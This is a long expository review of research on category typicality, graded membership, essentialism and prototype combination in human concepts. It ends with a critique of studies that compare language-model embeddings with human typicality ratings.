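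In a second study, he tried to avoid the problem by not mentioning degrees of membership in the question. Twenty students read about disputes, such as one in which John says that a strange animal is a bird and Jane says it isn't, and decided whether one of the two must be wrong or whether people can legitimately disagree. They accepted few disagreements over defined categories such as squares or odd numbers, and many over words like "friendly". They accepted more disagreements over animals and artifacts than over the defined categories, with 42% of the students allowing disagreement about a lizard and 20% about a dog. In pilot work, many of those who allowed disagreements about animals explained that John and Jane might be using different criteria, which is different from thinking that an animal can be partly a lizard.

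In 1995 Kalish again found graded membership for both animals and artifacts, and no difference between the two. Verges (2005), in *Perceived Subjectivity and Gradedness of Artifactual and Natural Categories*, suggests that the sample of 20 items was too small to show a difference. Diesendruck and Gelman (1999), in *Domain differences in absolute judgments of category membership*, used 293 items. Each of the 42 adults in their study judged either typicality or membership, so no one's typicality ratings could influence their membership ratings.

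People gave absolute answers more often about membership than about typicality for animals, but not for artifacts. At almost every level of typicality, they were also more likely to give an absolute answer about the membership of an animal than about that of an artifact. Diesendruck and Gelman concluded that people treat animal categories as relatively absolute and artifact categories as relatively graded. Zachary Estes found the same difference in 2003 using a simpler choice between "full member", "partial member" and "nonmember", and later research found it in young children too.

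This is better evidence against a single source than the robin and the penguin, because it holds typicality constant. If membership depended only on similarity, and in the same way for every category, people should give the same kind of answer about an animal and an artifact that are equally typical. The threshold model could fit this result if the curve for M rose more steeply for animals, so that fewer of them were borderline. But something other than typicality would have to make the curve steeper, and the model does not explain why it would be.

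Graded answers may also come from ignorance. Someone who is sure that a tomato either is or isn't a fruit, but can't remember which, may answer "sort of". But Malt attributes doubts about artifacts, such as whether a television is furniture or an electrical appliance, to unclear boundaries between the categories.

### Hidden essences

Diesendruck and Gelman use psychological essentialism to explain the difference between animals and artifacts. Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony proposed in 1989 that people believe a tiger has a hidden inner nature that makes it a tiger and causes its visible features, such as its stripes. People need not know what that nature is. Medin and Ortony described an "essence placeholder", a belief that there is something to discover. The theory concerns what people believe, so it could be true even if tigers have no essence.

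Much of the evidence comes from children. Frank Keil told them about a raccoon that had an operation to make it look like a skunk, and about a coffee pot that someone had turned into a bird feeder. Most children at every age accepted that the coffee pot had become a bird feeder. Preschoolers tended to think that the raccoon had become a skunk, but older children were more likely to insist that it was still a raccoon. In a study by Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman, most four- and five-year-olds thought that a dog would no longer be a dog without its blood and bones, but would still be a dog without its fur.

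Adults also treat membership in some categories as a matter of natural fact and membership in others as a matter of human decision. Verges recounts that they find "According to experts, a tomato is a fruit" more acceptable than "According to experts, a fork is a weapon". In 2002, Kalish asked people how a panel should classify a plant halfway between a marigold and a dandelion. Participants favoured scientific investigation for natural things like this plant and legislation for artifacts.

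Other results fit essentialism badly. Hampton asked people about an animal whose parents were zebras but which had been fed a special diet and had grown up to look and behave just like a horse. Only a third agreed that it was really a zebra, and only a third thought that a fruit from an orange tree was really an orange if special growing conditions had made it look and taste like a lemon. Kalish's students, too, gave many graded answers about a fish that had hatched near the waste pipe of a nuclear power plant and had grown long and thin, without fins. Malt found in 1994 that when people decide whether a liquid is water, they consider where it comes from and what it is used for as well as its chemistry.

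An essentialist can answer some of this. Hampton points out that people may have thought the diet had changed the zebra's inner nature, which would mean they were reasoning about essences. They may also have taken the question to be about which word to use, not about species. These replies are reasonable, but each makes the theory harder to test, because almost any answer about the animal, striped or stripeless, would then fit a belief in essences.

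Verges looked for a more direct link between what people believe about a category and how they classify things. In one study, separate groups of students judged 164 borderline items for membership, for typicality and for whether membership was a matter of fact or opinion. Items whose membership seemed a matter of opinion drew more "partial member" answers. In another study, people who were more inclined to see membership as a matter of opinion also gave more of these answers. But when she tried to change people's beliefs in two experiments, she could not show that this altered their classifications, so it remains open whether one causes the other.

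### Concepts as small theories

Essentialism belongs to a broader family of views on which a concept resembles a small theory, an approach Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin set out in 1985. A doctor making a diagnosis asks which illness would best explain the symptoms, rather than simply matching them to a typical case. On the theory view, people classify things in a similar way, by choosing the concept that best explains a thing's features. They class the creature altered by chemicals as a bird because its history makes more sense if it is a bird that had an accident than if it is an insect.

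Murphy and Medin also argued that similarity explains very little by itself. A tomato is similar to a cup in that both weigh less than a ton, and a zebra is more similar to a skunk than to a horse if stripes are given enough weight. Something has to determine which features matter, and they thought that people's knowledge of causes and purposes does so. *Respects for Similarity* examines this objection and describes it as the worry that similarity is too flexible to support the explanations psychologists base on it.

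Experiments have shown that such knowledge changes how people sort identical things. Deborah Kelemen and Paul Bloom showed people circles of various colours and sizes. People sorted the circles by colour if they believed they were animals, and by size if they believed they were machines. In a 1997 study by Emilie Lin and Murphy, people learned about an unfamiliar tool either as a hunting device or as a device for spreading fertiliser. Later they were reluctant to accept a version that lacked a part essential to the use they had learned, though people who had learned the other use were not. This happened even when they had to answer quickly, so people were not using the knowledge only when they deliberated over difficult cases.

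Hampton does not dispute findings of this kind, but he argues that they don't count against similarity, because a prototype can include features that nobody can see, such as ancestry. A child who learns to care more about a raccoon's parents than about its fur may have changed the content of the prototype but not the kind of concept. He also doubts that most people have real theories about furniture or fish.

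### One store with two sets of weights

If people rely on a single body of stored information, they must use it differently for the two judgments. Otherwise whales could not seem more typical of fish than judgments of their membership would predict. Hampton suggests that the difference could come from the questions themselves. Asking how typical something is of a category assumes that it belongs, which is why nobody normally asks how typical Sydney is as an American city. The features that matter are therefore those that distinguish typical members from atypical ones. Asking whether something belongs means comparing it with everything else, so people need features that distinguish members from non-members.

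Having a horse for a mother separates horses from other animals almost perfectly, so it should carry great weight for membership. But it cannot make one horse more typical than another, because all horses have it. Being brown can make a horse more typical, though it does little to separate horses from other animals.

An example with invented numbers shows how this would produce a reversal. Suppose someone's concept of a fish has just three features, weighted differently for judgments of typicality and membership.

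| Feature | Weight for typicality | Weight for membership | Whale | Seahorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual fish shape | 0.8 | 0.2 | yes | no |
| Lives in water | 0.1 | 0.3 | yes | yes |
| Has gills | 0.1 | 0.5 | no | yes |

The whale scores higher than the seahorse for typicality (0.9 against 0.2) but lower for membership (0.5 against 0.8). The person therefore finds the whale more typical of fish and the seahorse more likely to be one, despite having stored only one list of features.

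Rips had anticipated this move and thought it left prototype theory without content. If the weights can change with the task, a theorist can always find weights that fit the data. Whatever a rule requires can go into the prototype as a very heavily weighted feature, and the two theories then make the same predictions. Hampton answered that only a rule could pick out categories that are not linearly separable. But he knew of no direct evidence that natural categories are commonly like that, so this difference does not settle the dispute.

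The two-source theory has a similar weakness. If the core of "fish" is a definition that people know, the theory doesn't explain why they disagree and change their minds about borderline cases. The core could instead be a placeholder, a belief that some biological fact determines what counts as a fish. That would explain the inconsistency, because people would be guessing at the fact. But such a core doesn't predict which items they will accept. They would have to judge by the features they do know, much as in the threshold model.

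So the whale is evidence that people weigh appearance differently when judging typicality and membership, but it leaves open whether they use one store of knowledge or two. Hampton called his account of the weights speculative, but it suggests a test. Researchers could calculate each feature's weight from how well it correlates with the category's other features, first across only members and borderline cases, then with non-members included. The two sets of weights should predict which items will deviate from the curve, and in which direction, before anyone collects the ratings.

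## Whether prototypes can be combined into complex concepts

Most of the concepts discussed so far are familiar and have one-word names, but people also understand new phrases, such as "striped apple". They must work out what a typical striped apple is like from what they know about stripes and apples, because they haven't learned it by seeing many of them. A theory of concepts has to explain how they do this.

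Philosophers call the principle behind this ability compositionality. Szabó states it as the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Definitions combine easily. For example, Laurence and Margolis (1999) write in *Concepts and Cognitive Science* that a black cat is anything that is both black and a cat, even if it is sometimes unclear whether a cat is black or dark grey. Hampton writes in *The combination of prototype concepts* that prototype theory itself had no account of how concepts combine, so psychologists borrowed one from fuzzy set theory.

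### The minimum rule

Fuzzy sets grade membership from 0 to 1, and the usual rule for "and" takes the smaller of the two grades:

membership in "A and B" = min(membership in A, membership in B)

In 1981, Osherson and Smith tested this rule against the guppy, a small aquarium fish. Suppose a guppy scores .70 as a pet and .80 as a fish. The rule takes the smaller score, so the guppy gets .70 as a pet fish. Yet a guppy seems to be a better example of a pet fish than of either a pet or a fish, so its score should be above .80. The rule can never give a combined score higher than either of the original two. Zadeh's alternative rule, which multiplies the scores, gives .56, which is even further off.

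At first, this counterexample rested only on Osherson and Smith's own intuitions. Smith and Osherson (1982), in *Conceptual Combination And Fuzzy Set Theory*, therefore showed people 48 pictures of objects. One group of 20 rated how well each picture fitted an adjective, a second group rated how well it fitted a noun, and a third rated how well it fitted the whole phrase. The table gives average ratings for three kinds of phrase. Higher numbers mean better examples.

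| Kind of phrase | Adjective | Noun | Whole phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective irrelevant to the noun ("unsliced apple") | 8.71 | 7.25 | 8.65 |
| Adjective typical of the noun ("red apple") | 8.50 | 7.81 | 8.87 |
| Adjective untypical of the noun ("brown apple") | 6.93 | 3.54 | 8.52 |

The rating for the whole phrase was above the minimum in every row, by almost five points for phrases like "brown apple". Using the maximum instead fits the first two rows fairly well but not the third, and it would leave fuzzy set theory with no obvious rule for "or".

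Osherson and Smith's other well-known counterexample is "an apple that is not an apple". In fuzzy logic, the grade for "not an apple" is 1 minus the grade for "apple", and a conjunction takes the smaller of its two grades. If a fruit has a grade of .5 for "apple", it also has a grade of .5 for "not an apple". These rules therefore make it half true that the fruit is an apple that is not an apple, when this should be false.

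The guppy example is a problem for the minimum rule only if the numbers stand for typicality. Hardly anyone doubts that a guppy in a living-room tank is a pet, a fish and a pet fish, so its degree of membership is 1 in all three categories, which fits the rule. The contradictory apple concerns membership, and there the rule fails for any borderline case.

The rule combines two numbers, not two prototypes, and uses no information about why a guppy scored as it did, so neither example shows that prototypes cannot combine. Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype theory and compositionality*, similarly argue that many of the problems come from fuzzy set theory. In Hampton's account of their solution for the apple, they consider every way of drawing a sharp boundary through the borderline cases. Each boundary puts the odd fruit on one side or the other, so "an apple that is not an apple" is always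 false. The fruit's degree of membership can then be the proportion of boundaries that place it among the apples.

This solution does not help with the guppy, since it gives all clear members the same value. Hampton adds that it needs a way to order the borderline cases. Height provides the order for "tall", but it is hard to explain without appealing to similarity why a tomato should come before an olive as a fruit. He also doubts that people always hear phrases like "a dwelling that is not a dwelling" as contradictions, since this one could describe an office where someone secretly sleeps, or a house where nobody lives.

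Smith, Osherson and colleagues (1988) describe a case in *Combining Prototypes* which shows that replacing the minimum with another formula would not be enough. In this case, an object is halfway in shape between a block and a ball, and equally typical of both. It seems a better example of a round block than of a round ball, because it is round for a block but not for a ball. But any formula that uses only the object's scores for "round" and for the noun must give the same result for both phrases, since those scores are the same. A theory of combination therefore has to use what people know about blocks and balls.

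### Fodor and Lepore's argument

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore drew a much stronger conclusion, which does not depend on fuzzy sets. In *The red Herring and the pet fish* (1996), they defend what they call the Standard Objection to prototype theory. With its steps spelled out, the argument runs:

1. People can form and understand an unlimited number of new complex concepts.
2. They can do so only if concepts are compositional, so that having the parts and knowing how they combine is enough for having the whole.
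3. If concepts were prototypes, the prototype of a complex concept would therefore have to follow from the prototypes of its parts.
4. It often does not follow. Typical pets are cats and dogs, and typical fish are cod and trout, but a typical pet fish is a goldfish.
5. Concepts are therefore not prototypes.

The first premise is hard to deny. The second is more doubtful, because people might use general knowledge as well as the parts to understand new phrases. The fourth depends on what a prototype contains. If the prototype of a pet is a picture of a dog, it will not help much in working out what a pet fish is like. A list of weighted attributes, such as living in a home and not being eaten, would help more.

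### Changing the weights

Smith and colleagues tried to show how an adjective changes such a list. In their model, a prototype divides votes among the possible values of each attribute. Their illustrative apple has 30 votes for colour, 25 of them for red and 5 for green. Each attribute also has a weight, called its diagnosticity, for how well it distinguishes apples from other things. Typicality depends on similarity:

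similarity = sum over attributes of weight × (shared votes − votes only in the prototype − votes only in the item)

An ordinary red apple has all 30 of its colour votes on red. With a weight of 1, colour contributes 25 − 5 − 5, or 15, and shape and texture add another 6.25. For a brown apple of the same shape and texture, colour contributes 0 − 30 − 30, or −60.

The adjective "brown" then moves all the prototype's colour votes to brown and increases the weight of colour (doubling it in the example), but leaves the rest of the prototype unchanged.

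| Item | Similarity to "apple" | Similarity to "red apple" | Similarity to "brown apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red apple | 21.25 | 66.25 | −113.75 |
| A brown apple | −53.75 | −113.75 | 66.25 |

Each apple fits its own phrase better than it fits "apple", contrary to the minimum rule. Adding the adjective also raises the brown apple's score more (by 120 points) than the red apple's (by 45), in line with the ratings.

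To test the model, Smith and colleagues had 60 students list properties of fruits and vegetables, and turned these lists into votes and weights. Another 30 students rated how typical each item was of concepts such as "vegetable" and "red vegetable". The correlation between predicted and actual ratings averaged about .70 over ten concepts, and .88 for the four vegetable phrases. It was only .11 for "long fruit", which the researchers attribute to hardly any of the fruits being long. The votes and the ratings came from different people, so the success is not circular, although the researchers fitted four parameters to the ratings. One was the boost to the adjective's attribute, which was about 4 for fruits and 8 for vegetables.

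The model may also explain some goal-derived categories, such as "foods not to eat on a diet", which means roughly "high-calorie foods". If the phrase gives calories enough weight, people will judge examples almost entirely by calories and hardly at all by overall resemblance to other foods.

For phrases like "red fruit", the new prototype follows from the parts, contrary to Fodor and Lepore's fourth premise. But Fodor and Lepore's argument requires prototypes to combine generally, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge many phrases that their model cannot handle. "Fake" changes most of what people believe about an apple. People use what they know about apartments and neighbours to work out that an "apartment dog" is probably small and quiet. "Wooden" seems to change the expected size of a spoon as well as its material, though people may just be remembering wooden spoons they have seen.

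### Merging two sets of attributes

Hampton's model describes how people combine two noun concepts, such as "pet" and "fish". A person starts with all the attributes of both concepts. Any attribute that is necessary for either concept stays, and each of the others is given an importance between its importance for the two concepts. The person then drops the least important attributes and resolves any conflicts among the rest, always in favour of necessary attributes.

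| Attribute | Pet | Fish | Pet fish | Guppy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat | home | sea, lake or river | home | home |
| Eaten by people | no | often | no | no |
| Breathes with | lungs | gills | gills | gills |
| Limbs | four legs | fins | fins | fins |

The guppy matches the pet prototype on two attributes, the fish prototype on two, and the merged pet fish prototype on all four. It is a better example of a pet fish than of a pet or a fish because the merged prototype leaves out the pet and fish attributes that the guppy lacks.

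Hampton tested the model by having people rate how important various attributes were for single concepts and for their combinations. The importance of an attribute for the two single concepts predicted its importance for the combination well, with multiple correlations of around .8. Attributes that people considered necessary or impossible for one concept nearly always remained so for the combination. For "pets which are birds", people were also more likely to keep an attribute that distinguishes birds from other pets if it was consistent with being a pet. Singing, for example, is much more consistent with being a pet than migrating is.

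But some attributes came from neither concept. People said that pet birds talk and live in cages, but they did not say this of pets or birds in general. They may have remembered particular parrots, or worked out what keeping a bird at home would involve. Either way, they used knowledge beyond the two prototypes, so the merged prototype is not compositional in Szabó's sense.

Hampton and Jönsson, in *Typicality and Compositionality*, concede that prototypes are not strictly compositional but maintain that they can explain the same things as compositional concepts. In effect, they reject Fodor and Lepore's second premise. The reply is plausible for pet birds, since someone who had never seen one could still form a rough idea from the concepts "pet" and "bird" and improve it later. But it makes the theory depend on general knowledge, and Hampton admits that his model does not adequately explain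 how people detect and resolve conflicts.

### Sports which are games

If people judge membership in a combined category by similarity to a merged prototype, they should sometimes contradict themselves, because an item might be similar enough to the merged prototype but not to one of the two original prototypes. Osherson and Smith saw this as a reason to doubt prototype theory, since nothing can be a pet fish without being a fish.

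Hampton found that people contradict themselves by accepting something as a member of a combined category after rejecting it as a member of one of the parts. He calls this overextension, and found it in all seven pairs of categories he tried. For example, people said that chess was a game but not a sport, then accepted it as a "sport which is also a game". They also rejected blackboards as furniture but accepted them as school furniture. They even agreed both that school furniture is a type of furniture and that some school furniture is not furniture.

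The geometric mean of an item's membership scores in the two categories predicted its membership in the combination quite accurately. If chess scored .9 as a game and .4 as a sport, the geometric mean would be √(.9 × .4), or .6, whereas the minimum rule would give .4. One category often counted for more than the other. For example, being a sport mattered more than being a game in either word order, which Hampton attributes to sports having a greater number of important attributes.

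People also depart from logic when they combine concepts with "or" and "not". In one of Hampton's studies, no one considered a mushroom a fruit and only 60% considered it a vegetable, but everyone accepted it as a "fruit or vegetable". In another, most people in one group accepted desk lamps as "furniture that is a household appliance", while most people in a different group accepted them as "furniture that is not a household appliance".

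Chater, Lyon and Myers (1990), in *Why Are Conjunctive Categories Overextended?*, suspected that Hampton's method had produced some of the overextension. His participants had rated membership and typicality on one scale from −3 to +3. This forced them to rate every member above every non-member and may have encouraged them to judge membership by similarity. They had also judged the single categories and the combinations at different times, so some contradictions could have been changes of mind. Chater and colleagues showed that if people follow logic but sometimes forget or change their earlier answers, overextension should be as common as underextension, where people accept an item in both categories but reject it from the combination. They then ran three experiments with students in Edinburgh.

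| Procedure in the second session | Overextension | Underextension |
|---|---|---|
| Hampton's scale | 15.6% | 2.9% |
| Yes or no | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| Yes or no, single categories again (control group) | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| Four answers, including "just a game" | 10.0% | 3.4% |

In the control group, where the researchers combined people's answers for them by strict logic, overextension and underextension were about equally common. In the other groups, overextension was about three to five times as common. Each row comes from only eight people, but the pattern held under every procedure, so neither the scale nor changes of mind can fully explain it.

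Chater and colleagues proposed that people become more lenient when they must meet several requirements at once. Someone casting a tall, blond actor with a Scottish accent may settle for sandy hair and average height, and then describe the actor as tall and blond. To test this, they compared three groups of 12 people who combined no categories, two categories or three. The number of overextensions rose from 34 to 53 to 117.

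This result does not clearly favour leniency over merged prototypes, because averaging would also make a weak score matter less when there are more categories. If people average over three categories as they seem to over two, an item scoring .9, .9 and .4 has a geometric mean of .69, compared with .60 for an item scoring .9 and .4. Chater and colleagues regard the two explanations as compatible. They also found that only 3% of cases showed the pattern in the guppy example, where an item is rated higher in the combination than in both single categories. This may be because categories such as tools and weapons overlap much more than pets and fish do.

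### Prototypes as one part of a concept

Osherson and Smith's own solution was a dual theory like that of Armstrong and colleagues, in which cores determine membership and combine by ordinary logic. Smith and colleagues kept this view when they built their model, stating that a concept contains more than its prototype. Fodor and Lepore's argument is much less threatening to this view, because it rules out concepts that are nothing but prototypes. The prototype of a pet fish could come partly from experience with goldfish, as long as the cores of "pet" and "fish" determine what counts as one.

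Overextension is a problem for this view too. If a core determined what counts as a sport, and people used it in both judgements, they could not deny that chess is a sport and then agree that it is a sport which is also a game. Hampton takes such answers as strong evidence that many everyday concepts have no core of this kind.

Birds may be an exception. When people combined "pet" and "bird" in the first three experiments by Chater and colleagues, there were 28 cases in which they accepted an item they had rejected as a pet, but only one in which they accepted an item they had rejected as a bird (a mynah bird). They seem to treat something about being a bird as necessary. A core would explain this, but so would Hampton's model, which allows a prototype to include necessary attributes.

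## Comparing the human ratings with the internal representations of AI models

Psychologists collected typicality ratings to study people, but researchers now also compare the ratings with what artificial neural networks learn from text or pictures. A neural network represents each word or picture as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an embedding, which act as coordinates. Training tends to place words that people use in similar ways close together, so researchers can check whether "robin" lies closer to "bird" than "penguin" does.

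Typicality ratings are attractive as a benchmark because a network can classify things correctly and still organise them differently from people. For example, two networks might both classify robins, hawks and penguins as birds and reject bats, but one places robins near the centre of the category and penguins near the edge, while the other does the reverse. Both would score perfectly on a classification test, although the second might generalise to other birds more readily from penguins than from robins, which people would not do. Typicality ratings can distinguish the two networks because they rank the members of a category.

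Studies that make this comparison depend on three premises:

1. Average typicality ratings reflect how people's concepts are organised.
2. Distances between embeddings reflect how the network's concepts are organised.
3. If the ratings and the distances put items in the same order, people and the network share a structure, and if the orders differ, they do not.

If a network's internal representations rank the members of a category in the same order as people's typicality ratings, this shows at most that the network preserves some of the similarities on which those ratings depend. It does not show that the network has prototypes, because typicality ratings do not show what people themselves store.

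### A rank correlation for five birds

Researchers usually measure how close two embeddings are by their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (length of x × length of y)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The table combines average typicality ratings from the San Diego norms, where low numbers mean typical, with invented similarities to the word "bird".

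| Bird | Human rating | Human rank | Similarity to "bird" | Network's rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 2.04 | 1 | .52 | 2 | 1 |
| Robin | 2.16 | 2 | .41 | 4 | 4 |
| Hawk | 3.20 | 3 | .48 | 3 | 0 |
| Owl | 3.40 | 4 | .55 | 1 | 9 |
| Vulture | 4.74 | 5 | .38 | 5 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders. For n items without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

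The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ is 1 − 84/120, or .30. A value of 1 would mean the two orders are identical, and −1 would mean one is the reverse of the other.

The human ratings of dove and robin are only 0.12 apart, and another group of students could easily have put robin first. The sum of squared rank differences would then be 18 and the correlation .10. One swap changes the correlation much less in a list of 50 items, but a list of similarly typical items contains many near-ties, and a network gets a lower correlation for failing to reproduce an order that is partly due to chance.

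### Forty language models and three old sources

The best-known comparison of this kind is *From Tokens to Thoughts*, by Shani, LeCun and colleagues (2025). They digitised 1,049 items from three studies: 48 from Rosch (1973), 552 from Rosch (1975) and 449 from McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978). The revised version, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, covers more than 40 language models.

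Most of these models, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, learn by predicting the next word of a text. BERT, an older and much smaller model, learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. All date from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not cover the strongest current models.

Shani and colleagues first tested whether the embeddings fall into the same categories that people use. They grouped the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres among the items, assigns each item to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. They then compared the groups with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 when the groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

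They concluded that the models broadly recover human categories, since agreement was reliably above chance. But agreement was modest in their detailed table for one kind of embedding. BERT scores .20, .27 and .16 on the three sources, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scores .04, .03 and .01. The table should be read with caution, because its column for a related measure, normalised mutual information, contains negative values, which are impossible for that measure.

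For the second test, on typicality, Shani and colleagues say they correlated the human ratings with each item's similarity to the category name, but their table captions describe similarity to the category's centre, the average of its items' embeddings. The next table gives some of the correlations. "Input" is the fixed embedding that a model looks up for each word before any further processing. "Deeper layer" is the stage of processing at which that model's groups best matched human categories.

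| Model | Embeddings | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | Input | .38 | .28 | .25 |
| BERT large | Deeper layer | −.12 | .15 | .03 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | Input | .15 | .16 | .16 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | Deeper layer | −.11 | .02 | .05 |
| CLIP text encoder | Input | .53 | .32 | .29 |
| CLIP text encoder | Deeper layer | .13 | .06 | .15 |
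| Word2vec | Single set | .44 | .35 | .44 |

Most of the language models scored below .2, and larger ones did no better than smaller ones. BERT's score of .38 comes from the smallest source, which has 48 items. The best results came from the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and from word2vec, a method from 2013 that assigns one embedding to each word.

Word2vec's success suggests that the test does not measure how much a model has learned about birds. Word2vec's embeddings are its final output, whereas Llama passes its input embeddings through dozens of later layers. In a large model, those layers can hold most of the information about robins.

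A realistic target for these correlations is also lower than 1. If two people's ratings correlate at r, and each person departs from the common pattern independently, one person's ratings correlate at √r with the average of a large group. Barsalou found average correlations between people of .30 to .60, which implies that one person's ratings would correlate at about .55 to .77 with the published averages. Most of the models' correlations are well below this range.

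### Whether models compress better than people

The most striking conclusion in *From Tokens to Thoughts* is that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" representations that preserve nuance. It depends on a score that adds two costs:

L = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the information that a group label carries about which item one has in mind. For N items in groups of size n, it equals

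log₂N − (1/N) × (sum over groups of n × log₂n)

Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group. Shani and colleagues set β to 1, so that complexity and distortion counted equally, and treated a lower total as more efficient. If each of N items is in its own group, distortion is 0 but complexity is at its maximum, log₂N. If all the items are in one group, complexity is 0 and the total is entirely distortion. The groups formed by running k-means on the models' embeddings had lower totals than the human categories.

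Shani and colleagues scored the human categories by how spread out their items are in the model's embedding space, with no separate embeddings for people. K-means is designed to minimise spread in that same space, so it has a built-in advantage over the human categories.

For example, suppose a model's embeddings have only one dimension, with robin at 0, penguin at 4, trout at 5 and salmon at 6.

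| Two groups | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human categories: robin and penguin; trout and salmon | 1.00 | 2.13 | 3.13 |
| K-means: robin; penguin, trout and salmon | 0.81 | 0.50 | 1.31 |

K-means scores much better than the human categories by grouping the penguin with the fish, but that grouping isn't a more efficient concept of birds. The human categories score badly because the model's representation of the penguin is oddly close to those of the fish.

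For a given number of groups, no grouping can have lower distortion than the best one k-means could find. Human categories that differ from the tightest groups therefore have higher distortion, although differences in complexity could in principle offset this. The same would happen with a map made from people's own similarity judgments. K-means would find groups on that map at least as tight as human categories such as birds and fish, and by the same reasoning those groups would count as better compression than people's own categories.

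The size of the gap is still informative, since it would be small if human categories formed tight groups in the model's space. But that makes the score another measure of how well the model's groups match human ones, like adjusted mutual information, rather than a measure of how efficiently people compress. Shani and colleagues' second measure, the average entropy of a group, has the same problem if it is calculated from the model's embeddings.

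The score also adds bits to squared distances, although the two have different units. Multiplying every embedding by 10 would leave all cosine similarities unchanged but make the distortion 100 times larger. Comparisons between models, or between layers of one model, therefore mean little unless the embeddings are on the same scale. Differences in scale may explain the odd result in the revised paper that input embeddings appear to compress better than the deeper layers that do the processing.

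Other researchers have reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a different measure. The information bottleneck, a theory that Shani and colleagues also draw on, normally assesses a grouping by how much information it preserves about another relevant variable, not by how tightly it packs the items. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) take this approach in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* and treat human category systems as efficient. They find that some language models can develop human-like categories through the same principle, while others settle on systems that are too simple.

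The relation between compression and ability also depends on how compression is measured. Among 13 models, Shani and colleagues found no reliable correlation between L and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (r = −.20). *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), which defines compression differently, reports that models closer to optimal compression perform better on benchmarks.

### Problems in reusing the old norms

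The low correlations with typicality depend on the human data, not on the compression score. On Rosch's scale, a 7 covers both very poor examples and non-members. Shani and colleagues mention "bat" as an atypical bird in the 1973 data and "bandaid" as a less typical item of clothing in the 1978 data, but most people would say that a bat is not a bird and a bandaid is not clothing.

The benchmark lists "bat" under bird, which affects the tests of both categories and typicality. In the category test, a model loses marks for grouping bats with other mammals. In the typicality test, a model can earn marks by ordering robins and penguins correctly or merely by placing bats further from "bird" than either, but only the order of robins and penguins tests typicality within the category.

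The 1978 data are worse in this respect, because McCloskey and Glucksberg deliberately included unrelated pairs such as cucumber and furniture. Their appendix in *Natural categories* also gives the majority's yes-or-no answer on whether each item belongs to the category, along with how often people disagreed and changed their minds. A researcher could use those columns to remove the non-members. But the digitised version that Shani (2025) describes in *human-concepts* has only the item, category, typicality score and source, so it leaves out the membership judgements.

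The digitised 1978 set is also incomplete, with only 449 of the 492 pairs that McCloskey and Glucksberg kept. The dataset's description doesn't explain why the other 43, about 9%, are missing. They may be phrases or unusual words that were awkward to feed to a model. If so, the loss would not be random, since such items are probably less familiar than the rest.

The rating scales also run in opposite directions, which makes correlations easy to misread. Low numbers mean typical on Rosch's scale and high numbers mean typical on McCloskey and Glucksberg's 1978 scale, but the digitised version does not state the direction. In the first version of their paper, Shani and colleagues reported correlations for BERT of −.43, −.20 and .21, and explained that negative numbers meant agreement. That is right for Rosch's data, but a positive number means agreement for the 1978 data, so all three correlations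 showed agreement between BERT and the human ratings. The revised correlations for BERT's input embeddings are all positive, which suggests that they corrected the signs, although the caption still describes high human scores as meaning less typical.

Another problem is that the correlations appear to pool all the categories in each source. The revised tables mark correlations as statistically significant from about .30 in the 1973 data, .08 in the 1975 data and .10 in the 1978 data. Those thresholds fit samples of 48, 552 and 449 items, whereas a rank correlation within a single category of six items would have to reach about .89 to be significant.

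Pooling items from different categories can hide perfect agreement within each category. Suppose a model's similarities to "bird" are .60 for dove, .55 for hawk and .50 for vulture, and its similarities to "weapon" are .40 for gun, .35 for cannon and .30 for automobile. The order within each category matches the San Diego norms exactly. But in the human ratings gun comes before dove and cannon before vulture, whereas the model puts all the birds first, so the pooled correlation is only .54. The word "bird" may lie closer to most nouns than "weapon" does, which has nothing to do with typicality.

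Familiarity could push the correlations in the other direction. McCloskey argued in 1980 that it could account for effects credited to typicality, and how often a word occurs in text also affects its embedding. If word frequency correlated at .2 with the human ratings, as it did in San Diego, and at a hypothetical .5 with similarity to the category name, frequency alone would produce a correlation of .10 between ratings and similarities, about as high as many of the models in the study scored.

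The averages may also hide differences between people. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* analysed similarity ratings and feature judgments, and estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning in the population. A model could match one common way of thinking about birds and still differ from the average. The evidence is also limited by language, because most studies have compared models trained on English text with norms from English speakers, as Gupta, Haarer and colleagues point out in *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*.

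The age of the ratings is a smaller problem than it seems, because Scott's new averages agreed closely with Rosch's after almost 30 years.

### Words without sentences

Shani and colleagues chose input embeddings because, in their view, people in the original experiments also judged words without any context. But the students saw "robin" on a page headed "bird", so they knew which sense of the word to use.

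A word's input embedding combines all its senses. The embedding for "bat" covers both the animal and the baseball equipment, and the one for "orange" covers both the fruit and the colour. Shani and colleagues thought this was unlikely to affect their results because most of their items are concrete nouns, but by their own count the median item has two dictionary senses and the average is about 3.5. Category names such as "weather phenomenon" and "carpenter's tool" also have no single input embedding, so researchers have to decide how to combine the embeddings of their parts.

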